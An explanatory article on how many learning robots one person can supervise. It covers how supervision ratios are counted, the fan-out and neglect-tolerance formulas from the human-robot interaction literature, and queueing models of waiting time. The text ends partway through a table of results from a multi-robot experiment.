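# How Many Learning Robots One Person Can Safely Supervise

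## What a supervision ratio counts

A supervision ratio is the number of robots per person on duty. Projects that train robots in the real world need people to stop a robot that is about to break something, free one that has jammed, and sometimes take the controls. These people cost money, so the projects want each one to cover as many robots as possible. The number one person can safely cover depends on the robots, the tasks and the person's duties, and the ratio also depends on how the fleet is counted. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a large Google DeepMind project in which one person watched three to five mobile robots at a time, or up to eight stationary ones.

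### How robots collect their own data

A robot's policy is the program that maps its sensor readings to movements. To improve it, engineers need recordings of the robot acting in the real world, and autonomous collection lets the robot produce many of those recordings itself. The robot attempts a task, such as picking up a cup, while its cameras and joint sensors record. One recorded attempt, from the starting arrangement to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. A person or a program scores the episode, and a reset returns the robot and the objects to a state from which the next attempt can start. Engineers periodically retrain the policy on the accumulated episodes and load the new version onto the robots. The AutoRT fleet collected about 77,000 episodes over seven months in four office buildings.

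People most often have to step back in when the scene is reset between attempts. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm hang an oven mitt on a hook and then reset the scene by itself. About once in 100 attempts the mitt lodged under the hook or fell out of reach, and the arm could not get it back until the researchers tied a string to the mitt. Their rule of thumb is that a person must monitor the scene if resets fail even 1% of the time. Resets also take time when nothing goes wrong. *Mulligan* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which data a robot should collect, reports a session of 200 cable-routing attempts that lasted about 5.2 hours and yielded 104 minutes of recorded motion. The other two thirds of the session, about a minute per attempt, went on resets, placing objects and pauses.

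A robot in training is harder to leave alone than a finished product. A robot vacuum cleaner does a few things that its maker has tested, while a learning robot attempts things it does badly, because the engineers want data on them. In AutoRT, people driving the robots by hand succeeded in 82% of their episodes, and a hand-written picking program succeeded in 21%. RT-2, a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, succeeded in 4.7%. A failed attempt can leave an object on the floor or somewhere the robot cannot reach.

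A learning robot's behaviour also changes. When learning drives data collection, policy updates continuously alter what the robots do and record, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats as basic to such systems. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a shared policy on up to 96 two-armed robots at one site, and neighbouring robots in their system can run different versions of the policy at the same time. New versions can be worse than old ones; when the team trained on only eight robots, success on two of the five tasks fell below where it had started. A supervisor who has learned which mistakes to expect may therefore face different ones later the same day. Even with a fixed policy, the success rate on the oven mitt dropped over several hundred attempts in a day, probably because the cloth slowly lost its shape.

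### The supervisor's three jobs

The supervisor is the person responsible for stopping, recovering or correcting the robots, whether on site or remotely. All three jobs require the same person's attention and hands.

Preventing harm means watching for movements that could injure someone or break something, and stopping the robot in time. In AutoRT, every robot had a physical emergency-stop button and paused if it exceeded a force limit. At least one person had to keep all the robots in line of sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Some of this work comes before the robot moves. A language model proposed AutoRT's tasks, and a second check filtered them. In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 were unsafe or impossible; the filter caught 17, and human operators rejected the other 14.

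Recovering a stuck robot takes a restart that software can do alone or a hard reset that a person must do physically, such as righting a fallen robot or returning a dropped object. In a 96-robot run lasting one working day, Yu and colleagues logged 30 faults on 22 robots, with a new fault in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Their software restarted failed control programs without stopping the other robots, and operators did the repairs and scene resets.

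Routine resets can take more operator time than faults. Outside the lunch break, that fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute, and operators had to mark each one as a success or a failure and reset the scene. If that took 30 seconds per episode, half the gap per attempt in the *Mulligan* session, labeling and resetting would keep 12 people fully occupied. An average of 65 robots were running at a time, so each person could handle at most about five and would have no time left to watch them.

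Supplying demonstrations or corrections is the job that contributes directly to the learning. In a demonstration, a person drives the robot through the whole task so that the policy can imitate the movements. In a correction, the person takes over partway because the robot is going wrong, then hands control back. A correction is one kind of intervention, which is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over a robot that was running by itself. Projects can drop this job at some stages. Yu and colleagues used demonstrations and corrections to build their starting policy but collected none during the 96-robot run, so the operators handled only labels, resets and safety. Success at packing a phone into its box still rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

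This example, with invented numbers, shows how the jobs compete. One person supervises five robot arms, each at its own table, during an eight-hour day in which the robots stop for an hour of breaks.

- Each arm makes 15 attempts an hour, 75 in all. A reset program restores the scene after four attempts in five, and the person resets the other 15 by hand at a minute each: 15 minutes.
- Each arm jams or faults once an hour, and clearing it takes three minutes: 15 minutes.
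- The engineers want ten demonstrations an hour at two minutes each: 20 minutes.

That is 50 minutes of hands-on work in every hour, which leaves ten for watching. Over the seven working hours, the person has 70 minutes to watch without distraction for signs that something is about to go wrong, while the robots run the whole time.

The averages also hide moments when several arms need attention at once. For example, the person may be driving arm 2 through a demonstration when arm 4 stops with a jammed gripper and arm 5 starts to push a glass jar towards the edge of its table. Stopping the demonstration spoils the recording, but finishing it leaves arm 4 idle. The person can tell that arm 4 has a fault because it has stopped, but nothing alerts them to the jar, which falls unless they happen to look up.

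With eight arms instead of five, hand resets and jams would take 48 minutes an hour, and the demonstrations would bring the total to 68. The person would have to cut something, and watching is the easiest to cut because on most days skipping it causes no visible problems. With five arms, cancelling the demonstrations would increase the time for watching from 10 minutes an hour to 30.

Ahn and colleagues faced the same choice and explicitly prioritized demonstrations, because people driving robots produced the most varied movements. They kept each person's output of demonstrations at least as high as it would be with only one robot, and accepted that the robots running by themselves might get help less often.

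### Counting robots and counting people

The same fleet can have several supervision ratios, all arithmetically correct. Suppose a laboratory owns 20 robots. One afternoon, 12 are running and the other eight are charging, under repair or waiting for parts. Of the four people on shift, three are watching robots and one is at a desk labelling episodes.

| What the ratio divides | Robots per person | What it is good for |
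|---|---|---|
| Robots owned by people on shift | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | Planning staff for the whole fleet |
| Robots owned by people watching | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 | Very little; it makes the highest claim |
| Robots running by people on shift | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 | The labour cost of an hour of robot time |
| Robots running by people watching | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | How much each watcher has to keep in view |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, though nothing on the floor has changed. The last row matters most for safety, but even that is an average. When one of the three watchers takes the controls of a robot, the other two have 11 self-running robots to watch, or 5.5 each. If one of them then leaves to clear a jam, the last watcher has about ten. A staffing rule based on four robots per watcher would not account for these periods, when the risk is highest.

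The number of robots in a fleet can be much larger than the number running at once. AutoRT used 53 robots over seven months, but just over 20 ran at once at its peak. The site that Yu and colleagues used supports 100 robots, of which 96 took part in the largest run and an average of 65 were executing at any time outside the lunch break. With the same number of staff, a supervision ratio based on 100 robots is about 50% higher than one based on 65. Part of the gap between 96 and 65 comes from robots waiting for someone to reset their scenes. These robots add to the supervisors' workload but add little danger while they stand still.

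The people are harder to count than the robots because some of them work off site. Tutor Intelligence, a robotics company, runs a 100-robot site in Watertown, Massachusetts, to gather movement data. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that ten of the company's remote operators work from Boston. Dividing 100 by ten would overstate the number of robots per operator, because the other operators are in Mexico and the Philippines.

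Divided roles raise a similar problem. In *HELP* (2026), a method for training robots after their initial learning, two people typically cover twelve robots. A floor operator watches on site and does the resets, and a teleoperator at a control station takes over individual robots when the floor operator or a predictive program flags them. The overall ratio is six robots per person, but the floor operator watches all twelve, so twelve is the relevant figure for how many robots one person can watch. A useful report of a ratio therefore includes how many robots were running, how many people were watching, and what else those people had to do.

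### Driving, watching and answering questions

The supervision ratio depends more on what a person does for the robots than on the robots' hardware. In teleoperation, one person directly controls one robot's movements, so the ratio is one robot per person for as long as it lasts. The *Los Angeles Times* describes a worker in California who spends up to eight hours a day steering a pair of robot arms as they pour coffee into a mug. He also resets the task between attempts by emptying the mug back into the pot by hand. The ratio is the same when the operator is far away. A home-cleaning service in San Francisco had an operator in Mexico control its humanoid robot, and that operator was still busy with one machine.

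Projects exceed one robot per person by teleoperating only part of the time. When one person had three robots, the AutoRT system assigned teleoperation to fewer than a third of the episodes so that one person could do all of it. Across the project, people teleoperated about 4% of the episodes.

In on-site watching, a person stands within sight of several self-running robots, ready to stop or reset them. One person can normally watch a handful of robots this way. AutoRT's three to five mobile robots or eight stationary ones per person are typical under the line-of-sight rule, and the stationary ones were easier to supervise because they had a smaller range of motion. The ratio also depends on how often the policy fails. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), a training method in which a person rewinds a failing robot and corrects it, operators mostly watched one robot at first because the early policy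 failed so often. They could cover several once the policy had improved and a program could detect an unfinished step and call them.

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a robot's question or gives it guidance, such as which of two boxes to open, while the robot keeps control of its own movements. An answer can take seconds, so one person can in principle serve more robots this way than by watching them. The limit depends on how often the robots ask. Human-robot interaction researchers estimate such limits with fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep effectively active.

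Many systems that look like remote assistance are teleoperation on call. In *ARMADA* (2025), a robot that detects its own failure puts a request in a queue, and the next idle operator takes over its movements. During each takeover, that operator handles only one robot, and any other robot that needs help waits for a free operator.

Neither arrangement removes the need for someone nearby. A distant operator cannot pick an object up off the floor and sees only what the cameras show. *AutoEval* (2025), a robot cell that tests policies without an attendant, keeps a person on call. The cell confines the arm to a safe zone, reboots failed motors and repeats failed resets. It calls the person only after several tries fail, for example because an object has dropped out of the workspace. The cell can run unattended because harm prevention is built into it. A robot moving among people in an office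 has no such safe zone, so whoever prevents harm there has to be watching before any call for help arrives.

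## Fan-out and neglect tolerance

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can keep productive, based on how long a robot works between instructions and how long it occupies the person each time it needs attention. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the idea in the early 2000s, mostly for search robots, and tested it on people steering simulated robots through mazes. The estimate can be far higher than the number of robots the person could stop before the robots caused harm.

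### Two formulas for one ratio

Most robots do their job worse the longer nobody attends to them. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, drew this as a curve of the robot's effectiveness against the time since its user last paid attention to it. A robot's neglect tolerance is how well it stays effective as that time increases. They set a minimum acceptable effectiveness and defined neglect time (NT) as how long the robot takes to fall below it.

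Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, describe neglect time more simply, as the time a robot can run while its user ignores it. They add activity time (AT), the time a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, until it finishes, stalls or gets another instruction. The two differ whenever a person watches a working robot. For example, a user who distrusts a robot's distance sensor may watch it drive to make sure it stops in the right place, so the robot is active but not neglected.

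Interaction time (IT) is how long a person is occupied with one robot each time it needs attention. The robot may or may not be working during that time, and the overlap (O) is the fraction of the interaction time in which it is. Two equations connect these quantities, with FO for fan-out:

AT = O × IT + NT

FO = AT / IT

A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, so O is close to 1. The driver can't ignore it for more than a moment, so NT is close to 0. Activity time then equals interaction time, so fan-out is 1 and a person can drive one car. A factory robot stands still while engineers set it up, so O is 0, but after a day of setup it can run for days or months. If it runs for 90 days after one day of setup, fan-out is 90.

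Related work from the same university uses a slightly different formula. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write fan-out as

FO = NT / IT + 1

Here NT / IT is the number of other robots the person can help while the first one runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot.

If a robot runs for 10 minutes alone and then stands still for 1 minute while a person helps it, AT / IT gives a fan-out of 10 and NT / IT + 1 gives 11. The results differ because AT / IT is the number of robots working, while NT / IT + 1 is the number the person looks after. With 11 such robots taking turns, the person helps each one once every 11 minutes, so ten are working and one is getting help at any moment. If the robot keeps working during the help, as when a person drives it through a correction, O is 1, activity time rises to 11 minutes,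 and both formulas give 11.

The formulas differ by one robot, which hardly matters in a fleet of ten but matters a great deal when each robot runs for one minute and then needs one minute of help, because one formula gives one robot and the other gives two.

Both figures are upper limits. Eleven one-minute visits fill the 11-minute cycle, so the person's utilisation (the fraction of their time spent on interventions) is 100%. With five of these robots, it would be 45%. Reaching the limit would also require the robots to need help strictly in turn, because when two stop at once, one has to wait.

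The 10-minute interval is realistic for some learning robots. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose operator mainly has to load and remove material, about every 12 to 15 minutes. If each visit took a minute, AT / IT would give a fan-out of 12 to 15. Between visits, the operator ran electrical checks on finished parts instead of tending more robots.

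### Why help takes longer in a larger fleet

A person starts interacting with a robot before touching any controls. Suppose one of ten robot arms has stopped with a part stuck in its gripper. The person has to look over the arms and decide which one to deal with next, which Olsen and Wood call monitoring and selection. They then have to work out what that arm was doing and what state its table is in (context switching), decide what to do about the stuck part (problem solving), and operate the controls (command expression). Olsen and Wood found command expression to be a minor part of the total when several robots are involved.

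The first two parts grow with the fleet. Someone with one robot has nothing to choose between and rarely loses track of what the robot is doing. Olsen and Goodrich expected the time to find a robot that needs help to grow in proportion to fan-out or its logarithm, and the time to find the best one to help could grow faster. They thought context switching was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. When a person switches to a new robot, its front camera shows what is ahead, but the person has to remember or look up what is beside and behind it. Switching is harder when the robots have different abilities, because the person also has to recall what each one can do. Identical robots running different versions of a policy cause the same problem.

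Problem solving depends more on the difficulty of the task and the robot's intelligence than on the number of robots. If a robot can find its own way around an obstacle, the person doesn't have to plan that route.

Software can shorten the selection step, but each method has a drawback. A system that shows the robots in a fixed rotation leaves the person nothing to decide, but it may show a healthy robot while another is stuck. A system that shows the robot that seems to need the most help can misjudge need. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel, which the system would keep showing because the robot never makes progress, though the best course may be to abandon it. Projects can also split the work between people, as in *HELP*, where the teleoperator saves the time of walking between robots.

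If interaction time grows with the fleet, a fan-out calculated from measurements of one robot is too high. Suppose the 1 minute of help was measured with a single robot, and each additional robot adds three seconds of checking and reorientation. With eight robots, each visit takes 81 seconds. Helping the other seven takes 567 seconds, which fits within the 600 seconds a robot can run alone. With nine robots, each visit takes 84 seconds and helping the other eight takes 672, which doesn't fit. Adding three seconds per robot, an invented but modest figure, lowers the limit from 11 robots to eight.

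The error can be much larger if interaction time includes only hands-on work. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot on four tasks. The robot alternated between a hard task and its easier reverse, so that each attempt reset the scene for the next. A person stepped in only when a reset failed. The researchers measured how long the robot ran by itself and how long the recoveries took, and used these times to estimate one operator's utilisation with ten robots. The fan-out column below is AT / IT, calculated from the same times and rounded down.

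| Task | Robot ran by itself (seconds) | Recovery by a person (seconds) | Fan-out (AT / IT) | Estimated utilisation with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 | 21 | 117 | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 | 45 | 42 | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 | 42 | 32 | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 | 23 | 44 | 22.3% |

This table does not show that one person can supervise 117 robots. The recovery time excludes time spent watching the robots and choosing between them, and the operator had only one robot, so never had to choose. Qiao and colleagues present the utilisation figures as an estimate from one robot and warn that such averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

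### The maze experiments

The most direct way to find a person's fan-out is to keep adding robots until total output stops rising. Olsen and Wood call that level the fan-out plateau. Adding robots beyond it does not raise output and may reduce it if they keep needing attention. Finding the plateau takes a long time because it requires many runs at every fleet size with many people, and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours.

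To measure fan-out, researchers in one study gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. They admit this is only an estimate, since the idle robots are themselves a distraction.

They could not measure interaction time directly because most of it happens in the person's head, so they divided activity time by measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the fan-out equation is right, people who use the same interface should show the same interaction effort whatever kind of robot they control. This tests whether fan-out rises in proportion to activity time, but not whether dividing activity time by interaction time measured with a stopwatch would give the right number of robots.

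The task was to search a maze for ten targets as quickly as possible, and the display hid each area until a robot had visited it. People steered a robot by dragging a small square that marked its goal. There were three kinds of robot:

- A simple robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- A bounce robot deflected off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but got stuck in dead ends.
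- A plan robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and planned a route around them.

In early versions of the experiment, factors other than attention limited fan-out. When all the robots started in one corner, the area was too crowded for people to get many of them moving. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, and they avoided it by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze. Fan-out was also low because some students who were paid to take part one at a time made little effort, even though videotapes showed that they could do better. When the researchers switched to races between eight people in one room, with cash prizes for the first three places, fan-out became much higher and more uniform. A supervisor several hours into a shift may perform more like the unmotivated students than the racers.

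The table gives the mean fan-out in three series of races, with interaction effort in brackets.

| Race conditions | Simple robots | Bounce robots | Plan robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles fill 35% of the maze | 1.46 (3.06) | 2.94 (2.77) | 5.11 (2.88) |
| Obstacles fill 22% of the maze | 1.84 (2.88) | 3.36 (3.38) | 9.09 (2.69) |
| 35% obstacles, low-resolution display | 1.12 (4.48) | 2.47 (3.47) | 3.97 (3.63) |

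In the first series, eight people each ran eight races. Fan-out was 3.5 times as high for the plan robots as for the simple ones, while interaction effort showed no statistically significant difference between robot types. The same was true in the sparser maze, which supports the equation. The plan robots' fan-out was also nearly twice as high in the sparser maze, with the same software and interface. Fan-out measured in one environment is therefore a poor guide to fan-out in another, and a learning robot that moves from a tidy table to a cluttered one may need a new estimate.

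In the third series, the maze no longer fitted on the screen because of the lower resolution, so people had to scroll. Interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%, as one would expect from a worse interface, but it was no longer equal across robots, and the simple ones required significantly more than the other two kinds. Olsen and Wood attributed this difference to people spending nearly all their time entering commands for a single robot, and doing very little planning, when fan-out was barely above one.

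A fourth series varied the robots' speed and revealed a second departure from prediction. As the bounce robots' speed setting rose from 3 to 15, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. Interaction effort should have stayed constant, but it fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the decline to monitoring and context switching, which take less time when fewer robots are active. Each interaction took roughly 40% more effort with four or five active robots than with one or two. The four-part breakdown predicts this growth, so the simple division overestimates fan-out when someone measures interaction effort with a few robots and plans for many.

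The speed results also show that a high fan-out can be misleading. Slowing the robots down almost tripled the number each person kept active, but together those robots covered less ground. Multiplying fan-out by the speed setting gives about 13 for the slowest bounce robots and 24 for the fastest. A project could likewise raise its supervision ratio by running its robots slowly and end up with less data.

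### Measuring how long people will ignore a robot

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place in the maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times of robots that people were controlling.

Videotapes of the sessions showed why. People saw a robot heading into a dead end and redirected it long before it got stuck. They also didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems alone, so they set nearby goals they were sure the robots could reach. The researchers also had no good measure of how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention. They dropped the method and instead timed activity during real use, from each command until the robot stalled or got another command.

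Robotics teams can easily make the same mistake by relying on the average time a policy runs unattended before it fails, a kind of figure that Olsen and Wood found too high. A supervisor who has seen the policy knock over a glass will step in before that average time is up, so the workload depends partly on the supervisor's caution.

Crandall and colleagues measured neglect by making the operator look away from the robot. The method goes back to a small study in Crandall's *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (2003). Four people drove a real robot around a university building with one hand on a joystick while using the other to answer arithmetic problems, with five seconds for each. The arithmetic was a secondary task, meant to take up attention. The more of it people can do without the robot performing worse, the less attention the robot needs.

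In the 2005 study, 40 students guided simulated robots to goals in mazes. Students worked with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software locked them out of that robot for a random time, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the control method, and gave them a second robot to guide or two-digit sums to solve. When the time was up, they returned to the first robot. The researchers measured performance at each moment as the robot's progress towards its goal, relative to the progress it would make at top speed on the shortest route.

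The repeated cycles produced two curves for each control method. One shows how performance declines while the person is busy elsewhere, and the other shows how it recovers once the person returns. Recovery is delayed because the person first needs a few moments to understand the robot's situation, and performance can drop further in the meantime.

Neglect time and interaction time depend on a performance threshold, the lowest level of performance the designers will accept. Lowering the threshold lets the person leave the robot alone for longer, but bringing it back to peak performance may also take longer. A robot therefore has a range of neglect times, and the one used in the fan-out formula depends on how much lost performance the designers decide to tolerate.

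The three control methods differed in how much the robot did by itself:

- In teleoperation, the student steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles.
- In the point-to-point method, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction.
- In the scripted method, the student placed a series of waypoints on a map and the robot followed them.

After 30 seconds of neglect, the scripted robots still performed at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two methods were at or near zero. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) had found that performance under teleoperation dropped to zero after about half a second, because the robot stopped when the student let go of the joystick.

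A second experiment used a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students who played Tetris as the secondary task. The scripted method again held up better under neglect, but the point-to-point method reached higher peak performance, largely because the robot estimated its position imprecisely and sometimes missed its waypoints. Which method is better depends on whether a project is more limited by supervisors' time or by robot performance.

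Crandall and colleagues also extended fan-out to fleets of unlike robots. A team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. For identical robots, this gives a maximum team size of NT / IT + 1. Suppose one person supervises five arms that each run for 10 minutes and then need 1 minute of help, and adds a sixth whose new policy runs for 4 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Helping the first five takes 5 minutes, but the new arm can run for only 4, so the team fails the test. The test is strict because it allows only one visit to each robot per round. If the person helped the new arm, three of the others, the new arm again, and then the last two, the round would take 9 minutes and no arm would exceed its limit, though helping the new arm would take 4 of those minutes.

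To test whether single-robot measurements predict team performance, the researchers measured two control methods with 13 people, then had another 24 people each manage three simulated robots. The predicted ranking of the team set-ups by speed was almost identical to the observed one. Predicted and observed completion times also agreed closely in the easier mazes, although the researchers caution that the data were not statistically significant. In harder mazes with the simpler control method, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared near it. This worked because any robot could collect any goal and an idle robot did no damage.

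### What an average hides

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts well for an hour on average and then swings into someone's hand. If restarting it takes a minute, its neglect time is 60 minutes and its interaction time is 1 minute, so NT / IT + 1 gives a fan-out of 61. The injury counts only as the moment when useful work stopped, as a jam would. If the arm strikes the hand and keeps sorting, the injury doesn't count at all, and the neglect time is longer.

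The experiments did not measure safety directly. Crandall and colleagues scored robots on progress towards a goal, so a robot that hurried past someone at close range would have scored as well as one in an empty corridor. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, robots never crashed. Olsen and Wood noted that real robots do, but expected activity time to reflect the danger, because people would trust the robots less and intervene sooner. People can adjust in this way only if they already know what to distrust, which is hard when the robot's policy keeps changing.

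Averages also don't show how much a robot's behaviour varies. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson found that performance became less consistent as the mazes became more complex. Two robots can both average an hour before failing, even if one always fails at close to 60 minutes and the other fails after two minutes on some days and three hours on others. Their fan-out is the same, but only the first fails predictably enough for a supervisor to know when to be back.

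Crandall and colleagues recognised part of this. They based their threshold on average performance but suggested that a designer could instead ask to be "90% confident that the robot won't fail". If failures come at random, at a constant rate of one an hour, the chance that a robot has not yet failed stays above 90% for only about 6 minutes, and above 99% for about 36 seconds. With 1 minute of help per visit, fan-out falls from 61, based on the average time between failures, to 7 at 90% confidence and 1 at 99%.

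Even this stricter rule protects people only if the visits prevent the failure. They do when trouble builds up gradually, as when a cloth creeps towards the edge of a table and the person puts it back. If the arm swings dangerously at random times, checking it every 6 minutes instead of every hour prevents an injury only if the person happens to be watching at that moment and can act within the time to harm.

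In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings, and measured both output and safety awareness. They calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from activity and interaction times in simulation. They call this an upper bound because real-world delays and errors would lengthen interactions and shorten activity. Six experienced pilots then supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display, and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped flying by themselves and why.

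When the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, output per drone fell only slightly, from 39.6 inspection points to 38.2, so total output nearly doubled. But the pilots' score on questions about the state of the drones fell from 0.86 to 0.63. With 15 drones, the score was 0.61 and output per drone was 32.1. Pilots had already lost track of much of what individual drones were doing at ten drones, although that ratio looks excellent judged by output alone and agrees with the calculated 10.6. Short simulated sessions with six people can't settle where the limit lies, and Xu and colleagues treat 5 to 10 drones as the practical range.

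With 15 drones, the pilots largely stopped optimising routes and dealt with problems as they came up. One said that in a large fleet his priority was keeping every drone safe. His rule was to take manual control only when the autopilot couldn't solve a problem, such as a lost GPS signal. The system alerts pilots to a lost signal, but a pilot who relies on alerts gets no warning of a hazard the software fails to detect.

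## Waiting times when several robots need help at once

A robot that stops and calls for help does nothing useful until the supervisor reaches it. This wait reduces the number of robots one person can usefully cover, but the basic fan-out formulas leave it out because they assume that robots need help one at a time. The wait rarely endangers anyone, since the robot has already stopped, though hazards that no robot reports are a separate problem.

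### Adding waits to fan-out

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people who supervise several uncrewed aircraft (UAVs) and added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a robot runs for 10 minutes, needs 1 minute of help and waits 1 minute for it on average, fan-out is 10 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 6. Without the wait, it would be 10 / 1 + 1 = 11.

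Waiting time has two parts:

- Queue waits (WTQ) occur when the person knows that a robot needs help but is busy with another one.
- Waits from lost situation awareness (WTSA) occur when a robot needs help and the person hasn't realised it. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

A robot also waits while the person works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell include that time in interaction time.

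The experiment measured these waits with 12 people, most of them officers or reserve officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated UAVs attacking a series of targets. Each person completed a 30-minute session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. The software gave each of four groups of three people a different amount of help. One group got a text table of the schedule, and another got the same information as a graphical timeline. A third group's timeline also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested fixes. For the last group, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

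In the session with more changes, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% for the group whose computer did the arming and firing, and by up to 67% for the other groups. Queue waits averaged 35 seconds and waits from lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, so most of the loss came from people failing to notice that a UAV needed them. The researchers attributed a wait to lost situation awareness only when the person was doing nothing else, for example after forgetting to fire and leaving a UAV circling.

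The warnings about busy periods backfired. People kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted conflicts, lost track of the UAVs, and then had queue waits as long as those of the people with the text table. With three people per group, comparisons between the groups are tentative.

A robot that signals that it needs help should shorten the waits caused by a supervisor not noticing. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 16 people each guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. The robot sometimes got stuck. People who had set it a series of waypoints were significantly slower to deal with a stop than people who were steering it, because they had turned to the arithmetic. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. Alerts can't remove queue waits, though, because the supervisor already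 knows the robot needs help but is busy with another one.

### A queue with one supervisor

In a standard operations research model of how queue waits depend on fleet size, one supervisor looks after N identical robots. Each robot runs for 10 minutes on average before it stops and calls, and helping it takes 1 minute on average. Both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. A robot that has run for 20 minutes is no more likely to call in the next minute than one that has just restarted. The supervisor answers calls in the order they arrive and has no other work.

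Let r be the average help time divided by the average running time, which is 0.1 here, and let k be the number of robots that have stopped, including the one getting help. The other N − k robots are running, so calls arrive at a rate of (N − k) / 10 per minute, while the supervisor finishes one call per minute. Over a long period, the fleet goes from k stopped robots to k + 1 as often as it goes back. The share of time with k + 1 robots stopped is therefore (N − k) × r times the share with k stopped. Starting from zero and repeating this step gives the share of time for every k, relative to the share with no robot stopped. The shares must add up to 1, so the chance that the supervisor is idle is

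P(idle) = 1 / Σ N!/(N − k)! r^k, for k from 0 to N

With five robots, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.012 + 0.0012 = 1.7732. The supervisor is idle 56% of the time and busy the other 44%, finishing 0.436 calls per minute. Each robot therefore gets help once every 11.47 minutes. It runs for 10 of those minutes and gets help for one, which leaves 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds, of waiting.

| Robots per supervisor | Utilisation | Robots working | Calls that find the supervisor busy | Average wait before help |
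|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 35% | 28 s |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 59% | 1 min 5 s |
| 10 | 79% | 7.9 | 73% | 1 min 44 s |
| 12 | 88% | 8.8 | 84% | 2 min 38 s |
| 15 | 96% | 9.6 | 94% | 4 min 34 s |

Ten working robots together call for help once per minute, which is all the supervisor can handle, so on average no more than ten robots can be working, however large the fleet. Going from 10 robots to 15 adds fewer than two working robots on average and more than doubles the average wait for help.

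As robots are added, long waits become common much faster than one would expect from the averages. With five robots, about one call in 140 waits more than five minutes, or roughly one call every five hours. With ten robots, it is one call in 12, or about four an hour.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when their utilisation exceeded 70%. In this example, eight robots is the largest fleet that stays below that level, but their own formula gives a limit of six. With six robots, the average wait is 38 seconds and the formula gives a fan-out of 7.1, which is enough to cover them. With seven, the wait is 51 seconds and the fan-out drops to 6.4, which is too low. The formula is cautious partly because it counts some time twice. While one robot queues, the supervisor is helping another, and that help is already part of interaction time.

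In the model, time lost in switching between robots also lengthens waits. Suppose the supervisor needs an extra 15 seconds at the start of each visit to work out what the robot was doing. Visits become 25% longer, but with ten robots the average wait rises by about 70%, from 1 minute 44 seconds to 3 minutes. With five robots, it rises from 28 seconds to 45. The 15 seconds is invented because reorientation is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks when a person had selected a UAV, but not when the person had understood its situation.

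### People with two to eight robots

A study with human operators shows how well these formulas predict the best fleet size. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people manage teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Each session lasted eight minutes. When a robot reached an object, the person had to find a named city on a map before the robot could pick it up. This search stood in for checking a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out. The screen showed a notice beside any robot that needed an instruction, so people didn't have to work this out themselves.

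With two robots, people collected just under eight objects per session. The number rose until teams reached six robots, then levelled off. People lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six. The table gives the average times in seconds, and its last two columns show the results of applying the two formulas to those times.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | NT / IT + 1 | NT / (IT + WT) + 1 |
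|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
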